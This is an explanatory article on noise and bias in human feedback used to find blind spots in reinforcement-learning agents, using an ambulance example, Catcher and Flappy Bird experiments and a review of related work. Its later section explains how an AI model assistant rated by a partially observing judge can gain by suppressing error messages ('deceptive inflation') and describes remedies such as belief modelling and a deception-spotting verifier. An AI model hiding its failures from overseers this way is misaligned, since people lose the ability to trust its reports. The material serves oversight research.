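# Noise and bias in human feedback about AI behaviour

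## The agent, the judge and the blind spot

Human feedback about AI behaviour is information from people about whether an AI agent (a program that observes a situation and chooses actions) acts acceptably. A safety driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car gives such feedback, and so does a reviewer who marks a program's action as wrong. Developers mostly use this feedback to improve the agent, but they can also use it to train a second model that predicts where the agent will act unacceptably and a person should therefore step in.

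The second model learns from labels ("acceptable" or "unacceptable"), and three problems distort what it learns. State-representation noise occurs when the agent represents several different situations identically, so their labels are recorded under one entry and can contradict each other. Action-mismatch noise occurs when labels come from comparing the agent's action with a person's, because harmless differences count as errors. Trajectory bias occurs because people label the situations that somebody happens to pass through, so some situations get many labels and others get none.

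*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) first posed the problem in this form. The same group of MIT and Microsoft researchers reworked and expanded it two years later in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020). Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions work best.

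### Policies and long-run value

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a car, that means where it is, how fast it is going and what is in front of it. An action is one of the things the agent can do in that state, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards the agent goes through as it follows a policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the trajectory depends on the policy, because each action affects which state comes next. A cautious driver and a reckless one who leave the same garage are soon in different states.

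The agent receives rewards step by step and aims to collect as much as possible over the whole run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The long-run value of an action, or Q-value, is written Q(s, a). It is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Running a red light saves a few seconds and might earn a small immediate reward, but its Q-value is low because it also accounts for the collisions that may follow. The difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state shows how much expected return the agent loses by choosing the worse one. If the best action is worth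 50 and the agent picks one worth 47, it loses 3.

### The ambulance

Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When the agent encounters an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving instead of pulling over, because its representation has no feature that separates an ambulance from an ordinary large white vehicle. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, from MIT News, adds that such a car may lack the sensors it would need to tell the two apart. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the simulator contains no ambulances. The agent is also highly confident when it makes this mistake, because it drove past large white vehicles many times in training.

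The real state includes everything that matters at a given moment, including flashing lights, while the agent observation is the agent's representation of that state. Several real states can share one observation, which Murphy and others call perceptual aliasing. In Murphy's example, a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The simulator is a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the whole state, and the real world is a partially observable one, where the agent gets only an observation of a hidden state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the mapping is deterministic, so a given real state always produces the same observation.

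The judge has access to the real state. It can be a person, or another machine with better or merely different sensors (a lidar scanner measures three-dimensional shape but not colour, while a camera records colour). The 2018 and 2020 papers call the judge the "oracle" and give it two parts, its own policy for acting in the real world and the acceptable function A(s, a). This function returns 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not, the reverse of what its name suggests.

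Write π(o) for the action the agent's policy picks at observation o. Then the definition of a blind spot is:

> Observation o is a blind spot, B(o) = 1, if at least one real state s that maps to o has A(s, π(o)) = 1. Otherwise B(o) = 0.

In the example used from here on, the agent observes a "large white vehicle ahead" and always drives on. The vehicle is a van 90% of the time and an ambulance 10% of the time. Driving on is acceptable for the van, so A(van, drive on) = 0, but unacceptable for the ambulance, so A(ambulance, drive on) = 1. The observation is a blind spot because the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that produce it.

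The 90 and the 10 do not affect that verdict. The observation would still be a blind spot if the ambulance turned up once in a million encounters, though a judge who labelled a thousand encounters would probably never find out. An observation shared by different situations is not always a blind spot. If an agent cannot tell a white van from a white minibus but should drive on past both, the confusion does not matter. Which observations are blind spots also depends on the agent's policy and on how much the judge tolerates.

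A detector for unusual inputs would help little here, because large white vehicles are common and the agent lacks the features that would mark this one as unusual.

### Why not teach the agent a better policy?

According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the agent can't correct this kind of error by learning from its mistakes, because it has to choose one action for the observation and no single action suits both the ambulance and the van.

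To see what retraining would do, suppose that pulling over for a van causes a loss of 1 unit, in delay and annoyance to the traffic behind, and driving on past an ambulance causes a loss of 100. The average loss per encounter is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 units for always driving on and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for always pulling over, so a retrained agent would pull over for every white van in the city. If obstructing the ambulance causes a loss of only 5 units, always driving on loses 0.5 on average, and the retrained agent would still obstruct ambulances. Choosing at random between the two actions gives an average loss somewhere in between. If a model flags the observation as a blind spot, the agent can instead ask a person who can see the real state.

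The case for asking a person is weaker when one of the two errors does little harm. With the first set of penalties, always pulling over loses only 0.9 units, so asking is worthwhile only if it loses less than that. The case is strongest when both errors do serious harm, and abrupt stops on a motorway may well do so.

The theory of partially observable problems offers another possible solution. An agent can keep a belief state, a running probability for each hidden state given everything it has observed so far, and act on that. Murphy points out that computing the belief state exactly is intractable in general. The ambulance case has a more basic obstacle, because a belief state requires a model of the world that includes the hidden states, and this agent's model contains no ambulances to assign a probability to.

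Ramakrishnan and colleagues doubt that even extensive engineering closes the gap between the agent's representation and the true one. They grant that an expert who knew the true representation in advance could add missing features to the agent's, but note that nobody can specify the representation beforehand when the agent learns it through a deep neural network. In their view, finding the blind spots comes first, and repairs to the representation can follow.

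The aim is to learn a map from each agent observation to the probability that it is a blind spot, together with a threshold above which the agent treats it as one. The judge can label only a limited number of observations, so the map has to generalise to the rest. This requires assuming that blind spots do not fall at random but correlate with features the agent does have. The agent cannot represent "ambulance", but it can represent size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. Without such a correlation, a label on one observation would carry no information about any other. The assumption is plausible for ambulances but less so for a hazard that can accompany any observation, such as black ice for a car that has no thermometer.

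### Five ways to collect the labels

With corrections, the agent acts while the judge watches. If the agent does something unacceptable, the judge stops it and specifies another action. The agent then continues until the next interruption or the end of the task. Each interruption labels an action "unacceptable", and actions the judge doesn't interrupt count as "acceptable". A safety driver in a self-driving car is a judge of this kind, keeping both hands near the wheel but rarely intervening. The labels are informative because they concern the agent's own actions, but the judge has to pay attention the whole time.

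Demonstrations reverse the roles. The judge performs the task, and at each step the agent computes what it would have done. If the two actions match, the label is "acceptable". In compared demonstrations, every mismatch is labelled "unacceptable", even though several actions may have been good in that state. In reviewed demonstrations, the judge goes through the mismatches in a second session and says which of the agent's intended actions would have been unacceptable. The authors expect demonstrations to be easier to obtain than corrections, since the judge only has to perform the task.

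The last two ways don't use trajectories. A program selects real states at random, and for each one the judge either evaluates the agent's intended action or states their own action for comparison. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, because people do not give feedback on randomly chosen situations. They include random states to measure how much trajectories distort the feedback.

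| Way of collecting labels | Who or what selects the states | What produces an "unacceptable" label | State-representation noise | Action-mismatch noise | Trajectory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections (C) | The agent's policy, until the judge interrupts | The judge interrupts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compared demonstrations (D-AM) | The judge's policy | Any difference from the judge's action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
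| Reviewed demonstrations (D-A) | The judge's policy | A difference that the judge rejects on review | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random states, compared (R-AM) | A random draw | Any difference from the judge's action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random states, judged (R-A) | A random draw | The judge rejects the agent's action | Yes | No | No |

State-representation noise appears in every row because it comes from the agent's representation, so changing how the judge is questioned does not remove it. The design is useful because the other two columns vary independently. Compared and reviewed demonstrations cover the same states and differ only in action-mismatch noise. Corrections and reviewed demonstrations are both free of that noise and differ only in whose policy determines which states are visited.

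### Two games with something missing

The experiments use modified video games instead of roads. The agent trains in one version of each game. A second version, which stands in for the real world, contains a feature the agent does not represent.

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down from a random position at the top of the screen, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The agent represents only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical position. In the training version, the reward is the width of the screen minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit, so the agent learns to move under the fruit. In the "real" version, the left half works the same way, but some of the fruit on the right half is bad. For bad fruit, the reward is the horizontal distance, with a penalty of 100 if the paddle is directly below. On a screen 10 units wide, an agent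 whose paddle is 2 units away from the fruit earns 8 if the fruit is good and 2 if it is bad. Because the agent does not represent the type of fruit, it also moves under bad fruit, where the reward is lowest.

In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. It represents the heights of both pipes and of the bird, the bird's velocity and the distance to the pipes, and it can flap upwards or let gravity pull the bird down. It gets a reward of 10 for passing a pipe and a penalty of 10 for crashing. It also gets a bonus of 0.1 for flying above a certain height, so it learns to stay high and swoop down at the last moment. In the "real" version, the pipes are made of steel or copper, which the agent does not represent. Copper pipes near the ground can cause heavy wind, so at those pipes the agent gets the bonus for flying low and a penalty of 100 for flying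 high.

Both games are built to satisfy the correlation assumption. In one, bad fruit falls only on the right, and the agent represents horizontal position. In the other, the dangerous copper pipes are the ones near the ground, and the agent represents pipe height. This is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show whether real blind spots correlate this closely with the features an agent represents.

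### How to build a judge out of Q-values

All the labels in these experiments came from a simulated judge, a program that labels actions by their true long-run value. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built it in four steps.

1. They trained a separate agent on the "real" version of the game with all the features available, including fruit type or pipe material. This gave them the Q-value of every action in every real state.
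2. For each real state they subtracted the Q-value of every other action from that of the best action. Each difference is the loss from one possible mistake.
3. They sorted all these losses, from every state in the game together, from the smallest to the largest.
4. They chose a percentile and read off the loss at that point in the list. An action whose loss is below this cutoff is acceptable, and any other is not.

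A higher percentile makes the lenient judge more lenient. Its cutoff is 0.95 in Catcher, where it rejects only the worst 5% of possible mistakes, and 0.7 in Flappy Bird, where it rejects the worst 30%. The strict judge needs no percentile because it accepts only the best action in each state. It rejects a move towards a bad fruit even from across the screen, while the lenient judge lets the agent get much closer.

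The paper uses 0.95 and 0.7 because the resulting verdicts seemed intuitive for each game, for instance that being too close to a bad fruit should be unacceptable. This is reasonable, but it means that the choice of percentile partly determines which answers are right. A stricter cutoff creates more blind spots to find, so scores under the strict and lenient judges measure success at different tasks. The van and the ambulance are simpler. If driving on is the best action behind a van and seriously harmful near an ambulance, both judges accept it in the first case and reject it in the second.

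A simulated judge always sees the whole real state, applies the same cutoff to every label and responds without delay, whereas a person watching a moving car needs time to react. The noise and bias in the two games therefore come from the agent's representation, the comparison of actions and the choice of states, not from the judge's own mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work and expect them to bring smaller samples and additional kinds of noise.

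## State-representation noise, or one observation for many states

Suppose the agent drives past ten large white vehicles, of which nine are vans and one is an ambulance. A judge who can tell them apart correctly labels nine of these actions "acceptable" and one "unacceptable". But the agent represents all ten vehicles as the same state, "large white vehicle ahead", so it can't tell which label belongs to which vehicle.

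In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' account, the judge labels the agent's action π(o) in a real state s, which gives the pair (s, A(s, π(o))). The agent can store that label only with its own observation, as (o, A(s, π(o))). To learn where its blind spots are, it would need (o, B(o)), where B(o) is the blind-spot label for the observation. State-representation noise is the gap between the stored label, which concerns one real state, and B(o), which concerns every real state that shares the observation.

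This noise occurs only at blind spots, because correct labels for an observation contradict each other only when the agent's action is acceptable in some of the real states behind it and unacceptable in others. If the action is acceptable in all of those states, every correct label is "acceptable", which matches B(o) = 0. If it is unacceptable in all of them, the labels also agree with each other.

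### What a run of "acceptable" labels is worth

An observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is harmful in even one of the real states behind it. A single "unacceptable" label therefore proves a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that the observation is safe, because the next vehicle that looks the same to the agent may be an ambulance. The single label is proof only if it is correct and concerns the agent's own action, which rules out labels that come from comparing the agent's action with a person's.

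Let f be the share of encounters with an observation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. For the large white vehicle, f is 0.1. If the encounters are independent, each label misses the fault with probability 1 − f, and k labels all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. For ten labels that is 0.9^10, or 0.35, so a judge who watches ten encounters has about one chance in three of seeing only vans. It takes 29 labels to bring this probability below 0.05. When f is small, the number needed is roughly 3/f.

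A run of "acceptable" labels is still evidence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues remarked in 2018 that the agent can use the number of such labels to judge how likely a blind spot is, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the prior, the probability that the observation is a blind spot before anyone labels it. If it is a blind spot, k labels all read "acceptable" with probability (1 − f)^k. If it is safe, they do so with certainty. The probability of a blind spot after k "acceptable" labels and no others is therefore:

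> p(1 − f)^k / (p(1 − f)^k + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and k = 10, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 and the bottom is 0.87, so the ten labels cut the probability from 0.2 to about 0.08. They lower it much less for rarer faults, as the table shows for the same prior.

| Share f of harmful encounters | Labels needed to bring the chance of missing the fault below 0.05 | Probability of a blind spot after 10 "acceptable" labels | After 100 |
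|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.08 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

These figures assume that f and p are known and that the encounters are independent. Nobody knows f or p in advance, so a working system has to estimate them from the labels. Ten camera frames of the same van are not independent encounters, because they give ten labels but only one draw from the vehicles on the road.

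### Why a majority vote fails

Taking the most common label, the usual remedy for contradictory labels, almost always gives the wrong answer here. Most of the labels in a batch of ten will be "unacceptable" only if at least six of the ten vehicles are ambulances, and with f = 0.1 the probability of that is about 0.00015. Yet 65% of such batches contain at least one "unacceptable" label, which is enough to show that the behaviour is unacceptable.

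Collecting more labels makes the majority vote worse. It finds the blind spot 10% of the time with one label and almost never with ten, and the same decline occurs for any f below one half. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this in Catcher, where a majority vote classified most regions as safe because "acceptable" labels were so much more common, although the labels in that experiment also contained false alarms from comparing actions.

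When the labels are direct and correct, the right rule is to call an observation a blind spot as soon as it has one "unacceptable" label. But under this rule, a single mistaken label is enough to flag a safe observation. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable actions, a safe observation has a 25% chance of at least one false "unacceptable" after 29 labels and a 63% chance after 100. Finding a rare fault takes more labels, which also makes a false alarm more likely.

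### Other reasons why labels vary

Contradictions in feedback can come from the judges or from the agent's representation, and more careful judges reduce only the first kind. Replaying each encounter to several judges, with everything in the real state visible, would separate the two. If the judges disagree about the same encounter, at least one of them has made a mistake or they hold different standards. If they agree about every encounter, but their verdicts still differ between encounters that the agent records identically, the cause is state-representation noise.

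Chance is another source of noise. The same overtaking manoeuvre in the same real state may end well on one run and badly on another, depending on whether an oncoming driver happens to speed up. A judge who labels actions by their long-run value gives both runs the same label, since that value averages over what may happen next. A person who labels by the outcome would give them different labels, and better sensors on the agent would not prevent this, because both runs start from the same state.

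The noise is also not a sign of novelty, since large white vehicles are familiar. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make a similar point about methods that measure an agent's uncertainty, and mention a robot that moves slowly where it is unsure and faster where it is confident. A car built this way would pass the ambulance at full speed, because it would confidently treat the ambulance as an ordinary large white vehicle.

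### Aliasing, bags and unlabelled examples

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They studied agents that attend to only a few objects at a time, and showed that the resulting confusion between situations destabilises the standard learning algorithms. Such an agent has to look at the right objects to learn the task, but it has to know the task to tell which objects are the right ones. It can at least look at other objects, whereas the driving agent cannot adjust its sensors or attention in any way that would let it recognise the ambulance as an ambulance.

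*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* uses the term more narrowly, for situations that look the same but require different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forward but must decide whether to back up based on whether a battery charger is behind it. Aliasing in this narrower sense does not always produce a blind spot, because a lenient judge may accept the agent's action in both situations. An agent can also have a blind spot without aliasing, if it has learned a bad action for a situation that it represents accurately.

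The rule that one bad case decides the whole has a counterpart in multiple-instance learning, which Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez developed for ambiguous training examples (*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, 1997). The learner receives "bags" of instances. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) define a bag as positive if at least one instance in it is positive, and negative only if every instance is negative. They applied the approach to predicting drug activity, among other problems.

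An agent's observation is such a bag, and the real states behind it are the instances. In multiple-instance learning, the learner sees the instances and knows the bag's label, but not which instance is responsible for it. The agent instead gets labels for single instances that it can't tell apart, and has to infer the bag's label from the sample the judge happened to see. Methods from that field therefore don't transfer directly, although the rule relating a bag's label to those of its instances still applies.

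Learning from positive and unlabelled examples fits the data more closely. In this approach, some examples are confirmed positives and the rest may be positive or negative. Observations with at least one "unacceptable" label are the confirmed positives, and all the others are strictly speaking unlabelled, however many "acceptable" labels they have. Many such methods assume that the confirmed positives are a random sample of all positives. Blind spots violate that assumption because the chance of confirming one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The confirmed cases are therefore mostly common faults in places the judge saw often, and a model that treats them as typical will underestimate the rest.

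### Should one harmful state be enough?

Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every observation on a public road a blind spot. Driving at the speed limit past a row of parked cars is almost always fine, but in one of the real states that produce that observation, a child is about to run out. A perfectly accurate detector would flag the whole street, and the agent would never stop asking for help. The two games avoid this problem because each hides only one feature.

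A lenient judge considers how severe a mistake would be, but the definition doesn't include how likely it is. An alternative is to multiply severity by probability and flag an observation when the expected loss exceeds the penalty for asking for help. With the earlier penalty of 100 units for obstructing an ambulance, driving on has an expected loss of 10 units per encounter if one in ten large white vehicles is an ambulance. If only one in a million were, the expected loss would be 0.0001 units, which is smaller than the penalty for almost any request for help. A one-in-a-million harm would need a penalty of 10 million units to produce the same expected loss as the common ambulance. Some people would set the penalty that high when lives are at stake.

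Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) propose an expected-loss approach in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. Their agents cause side effects that the designers left out of the model. Where one agent state covers several real states of different severity, they propose using the average penalty, weighted by how likely each real state is. They consider only effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, for which an average is easier to defend than it would be for dangerous ones.

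The "at least one" definition has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the value of f, which varies with circumstances. f rises on the road to a hospital and changes again when the car is sold to another city, whereas a state that was harmful once remains possible. The definition also lets the agent use a label without knowing frequencies or how bad the outcomes would be. The advantage of the probabilistic version is that evidence can support it. If a judge labels 2,995 independent encounters and rejects none, that reasonably supports the claim that f is below 0.001, though no amount of labelling would support the claim that f is zero.

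"At least one" is probably best used for reading labels, and expected loss for deciding whether a person should step in. For the large white vehicle with a prior of 0.2, the expected loss from driving on is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units before any labels, and 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 units after ten "acceptable" labels. If the attention needed from a person counts as a loss of one unit, asking is worthwhile before the labels but not after them.

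### Taking the decisive feature away

Saisubramanian and colleagues also directly tested how a missing feature affects learning. In their simulation, a robot pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid to a goal as fast as it can. Pushing over some surfaces incurs a penalty of 5 or 10, which the robot can learn about only from feedback. It uses the feedback to build a model of the penalty, then plans a new route. The robot learned to avoid most of the penalty under several kinds of feedback when its model included both the surface type and whether it was pushing the box. The researchers then removed the surface type. The robot now received conflicting feedback for what looked like the same situation, and it became worse at avoiding the penalty. The same happened in a driving task when the model included the car's speed but not whether there were puddles or pedestrians.

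If a fifth of all pushes cross a surface with a penalty of 10 and the rest have no penalty, a model whose only input is "pushing" predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. A detour round the rug takes more pushes than the straight route, so the model predicts a higher total penalty for the detour.

This was a harder test than Catcher. The robot tracks its position, which would have correlated with a rug that stays in place, but the penalty model did not use position, so it could not learn from that correlation.

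### When the missing feature is the past

Some features are missing from the state representation because they depend on past events. A passenger may not mind if the car drives fast through one puddle, but may well mind if it does so all the way home. The tenth puddle can look identical to the first, and the car does the same thing at both. The only difference is how many puddles it has already driven through, which a navigation program doesn't need to track.

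The definition of a blind spot can cover this if the real state includes the history. "Puddle ahead, none splashed so far" and "puddle ahead, nine splashed" are then two real states that share the same observation. Researchers call such harms non-Markovian, meaning they depend on more than the current state and action.

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, label whole trajectories as harmless, mild or severe, instead of labelling single actions. In their version of the box-pushing task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug is mild and anything beyond that is severe. From these labels they learn a finite state controller, a machine with a handful of nodes. Each step of the trajectory moves the controller from one node to another, so the current node is a compressed record of what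 has happened so far. At the end, the controller outputs one of the three labels.

With four nodes, the controller classified 67% of new box-pushing trajectories correctly. With eight nodes, it reached 91% after training on 75 labelled trajectories. The agent then planned with the controller's node added to its state. The original policy had caused severe harm in about 95% of simulated runs. The new policy caused none when the agent was allowed to do up to 20% worse at its main task. With a limit of 15%, the planner found no solution.

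This is good evidence that a little memory can make up for missing history. The designers gave the controller a list of relevant features, such as puddles, pedestrians and high speed, and the agent could observe all of them at every step. Memory would not help in the ambulance example, because an agent that can't tell ambulances from vans would only keep an accurate count of large white vehicles. The method also assumes error-free training labels, and the researchers leave noisy labels to future work.

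### Changing the surroundings instead

If an agent can't represent a distinction, people can sometimes change its environment to remove the distinction. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of Amazon, which covered warehouse skylights so that glare would not disturb its robots. The paper proposes that users make small changes of this kind after an agent is in service. The agent plans its route and shows the user sample trajectories. The user estimates the harm and picks the change with the largest reduction in harm after subtracting the cost of the change. The agent then plans again, and the user reverses the change if the agent can no longer do its task well enough. The cycle stops when the remaining harm is tolerable or no further change is worth its cost.

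In the driving simulation, the penalty is 5 units for going fast through a deep pothole, 2 for going fast through a shallow one, and 2 for filling either. For one car on a single trip, filling the deep pothole gains 3 units and filling the shallow one gains nothing. Once two cars use the road, the shallow one is worth filling too.

In terms of the earlier calculation, shaping lowers f, ideally to zero, and leaves the agent's representation unchanged. The agent's ignorance even helps, because a robot that doesn't represent rugs will take the same route after somebody rolls up the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that an agent's policy stays the same if a change affects only features the policy doesn't depend on. In the box-pushing simulation, at most five sample trajectories were enough to find a change that prevented the harm. Feedback on the agent's actions did no better than leaving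 the agent alone when the feedback wasn't generalised to new situations.

Unlike a real user, the simulated user was given the penalty for every kind of harm and a list of 24 ready-made changes. The paper also reports a survey of people's willingness to take part, with 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. About 74% said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would install a pothole sensor for a self-driving car. These are stated intentions, and the second figure is weaker support than it looks because the sensor slows the car down rather than changing the road.

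Shaping also requires that someone has already found the problem and controls the place where it occurs. Nobody can clear ambulances off the road the way a householder can move a rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a permanent change may interfere with the agent's later tasks or with other agents that share the space.

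## Judges who cannot see or locate the fault

The simulated judge in the two games sees the whole real state, never errs and reacts immediately. The rules for interpreting labels depend on this. One "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot only if the judge saw what happened. A run of "acceptable" labels lowers the probability of a blind spot by the calculated amount only if the judge would have caught a fault. Any label is informative about an observation only if it is attached to the step where the judged behaviour occurred.

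If a judge can err, an "unacceptable" label is no longer proof of a blind spot and can be only weak evidence. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unacceptable actions but also rejects 5% of acceptable ones. An observation has a prior probability of 0.2 of being a blind spot, and if it is one, a share f = 0.1 of encounters is harmful. One encounter then produces an "unacceptable" label with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 if the observation is a blind spot and 0.05 if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the label raises the probability of a blind spot from 0.2 to 0.40, whereas a perfect judge's label would raise it to 1. With f = 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.23, so a single label provides almost no evidence of a rare fault.

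More labels can make up for a judge's errors if those errors are independent, which they aren't when they come from something the judge can't see.

### Rating what seems to have happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) reverse the ambulance example. Their agent sees the whole state, and the judge sees only part of it. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of outputs or runs and developers train a model on those choices. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while the judge sees only the log.

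Let s be a sequence of states, G(s) its return and o what the judge observes of it. After observing o, the judge assigns each possible sequence a probability B(s | o), and rates the run by its expected return under that belief:

> V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The judge then prefers o to another observation o′ with probability

> 1 / (1 + exp(−β [V(o) − V(o′)]))

where a larger β means more consistent choices. The judge in this model is honest and reasons sensibly. Lang and colleagues regard that as optimistic, and expect real feedback to be at least as troublesome.

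In an invented example, an assistant tries to install a package and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −5, and not trying 0. A failure whose message the assistant suppressed is worth −6, because the user finds out later. When the log contains nothing about the package, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and that otherwise the assistant never tried. The judge therefore rates that log 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, against −5 for a visible error. With β = 1, the judge prefers the log that doesn't mention the package 99% of the time. A judge who saw everything would prefer the visible error to the hidden failure 73% of the time.

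Averaged over successes and failures, leaving messages visible is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, and the judge rates it at 0.5. Suppressing them is worth 0, but the judge rates it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7. Suppression gets the higher rating unless the judge puts the chance that an empty log hides a failure above five in six. Lang and colleagues calculated the same kind of threshold for their version of the example, and the policies they trained in simulation switched behaviour at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

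A suspicious judge makes the opposite mistake. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a judge who suspects the assistant of skipping the work marks it down. The "unacceptable" label is false, even though the judge wasn't careless. Asking more judges doesn't help if they all read the same log with the same suspicion, because they will agree on the wrong label.

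What does training on such ratings favour? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate a result from the 2024 work as an inequality. Let J be a policy's true expected return and J_obs its expected return as the judge rates it. If the judge rates policy π′ highest but π* is truly best, then

> [J_obs(π′) − J(π′)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π′)

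This follows from J_obs(π′) ≥ J_obs(π*). A worse policy can score at least as high as the best one only if the judge overrates it by comparison by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the example, suppression loses 0.5 and the judge overrates it by 2.7.

Lang and colleagues also prove that, when the same states always produce the same observation, such a policy must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways: it makes the judge overestimate it more ("deceptive inflation"), or it gives up some true return to stop the judge underestimating it ("overjustification"). An assistant overjustifies if it fills the log with unwanted detail so that nobody doubts its work. Both definitions concern average errors in the judge's estimate, so neither requires the agent to intend anything.

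### What feedback cannot reveal

A learner that knew the judge's beliefs could try to work backwards from the ratings to the true values. This works only sometimes, because each rating reflects an average over everything the judge thinks may have happened.

A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant switched error messages off. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that messages were on. If success is worth 6 either way, the judge rates it 6. The rating would also be 6 if success were worth 5 with messages on and 15 with them off, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The judge would make the same choices in both cases, so even infinitely many comparisons can't reveal which pair of values is right. If success is really worth 6 either way, an agent trained on the values 5 and 15 would wrongly learn to switch messages off every time.

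In general, the learner can't tell G from G + G′ if G′ averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation and could arise from some reward function. Lang and colleagues call the set of these G′ the ambiguity. In the example, G′ is −1 with messages on and +9 with messages off. Feedback from a second judge who put the chance at 50% would distinguish the two pairs of values, since they would then average 6 and 10, but the learner would have to know what both judges believe.

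The researchers tested the correction in four settings with a simulated judge whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard training picked a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that accounted for the beliefs picked the best policy in three. Their theory left an ambiguity in two of the settings, and they attribute the failure in one to that ambiguity and the success in the other to luck. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

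B is hard to use in practice because it needs a probability for every possible sequence of states, and nobody watching an assistant forms such beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace sequences with features. A feature is something a person might care about in a run, and a belief lists how strongly each feature seems to be present. The paper cites an early experiment in which a robot hand hovered in front of a ball and people watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped it. A learning algorithm that is given the viewer's beliefs can credit a good rating to "ball grasped" instead of to hovering.

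Suppose the judge rates one clip 4, believing that the hand grasped the ball, and another 1, believing that it grasped the ball and scratched the table. Under the model's assumption that values add, grasping is worth 4 and scratching −3. The learner can now assign the hovering run its true value of 0, even if that was the clip the judge rated 4. If no clip makes the judge believe there was a scratch, the value of scratching stays unknown. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the combinations of features the judge believes in linearly span all those that can occur, which removes the ambiguity.

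Nobody has a list of a real person's features. The proposed solution is a "covering" model, which is rich enough to reproduce any values and ratings consistent with the person's true belief model. It could be built from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, provided that a linear map can translate those representations into the person's features. Proofs and constructed examples support the proposal, but there are no experiments, so it is still unknown whether existing models meet this condition.

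Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify these belief models by hand, which does not carry over to agents that work in open-ended language. They train a second model to read the agent's whole run and point out misleading conduct, and have a fixed verifier check its claims. In their tests, on agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced misleading conduct more than the strongest alternatives did. Their guarantee requires the verifier's errors to be small enough that a correct report always scores above an incorrect one. The method replaces a judge who sees only part of what happened with one who sees more. That seems the sounder approach wherever a full record exists, though it can't help with facts that never reach the record.

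### When silence counts as approval

Because corrections treat silence as approval, a judge who looks away for a moment produces false "acceptable" labels without doing anything at all.

If the judge misses a share m of the faults, the chance that an encounter with a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" label falls from f to f(1 − m). With f = 0.1 and a judge who misses half the faults, it takes 59 encounters instead of 29 to bring the chance of seeing no such label below 5%. Ten encounters without a label lower a prior of 0.2 that the blind spot exists to 0.13 instead of 0.08. If the judge never notices this kind of fault, the lack of labels is not evidence that the blind spot is absent, even after many encounters.

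An attentive judge may also stay silent for reasons other than approval. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to interrupt a robot as depending on the effort of interrupting, the harm the person expects, and what the person predicts the robot will do. Someone watching a clumsy robot handle a jar is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The prediction matters because the person usually has to interrupt before seeing the action, so silence may mean that they expected the robot to do something else. A learner could give silence less weight where interrupting is hard, but it would need a model of the judge to do so.

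### Interruptions that arrive late

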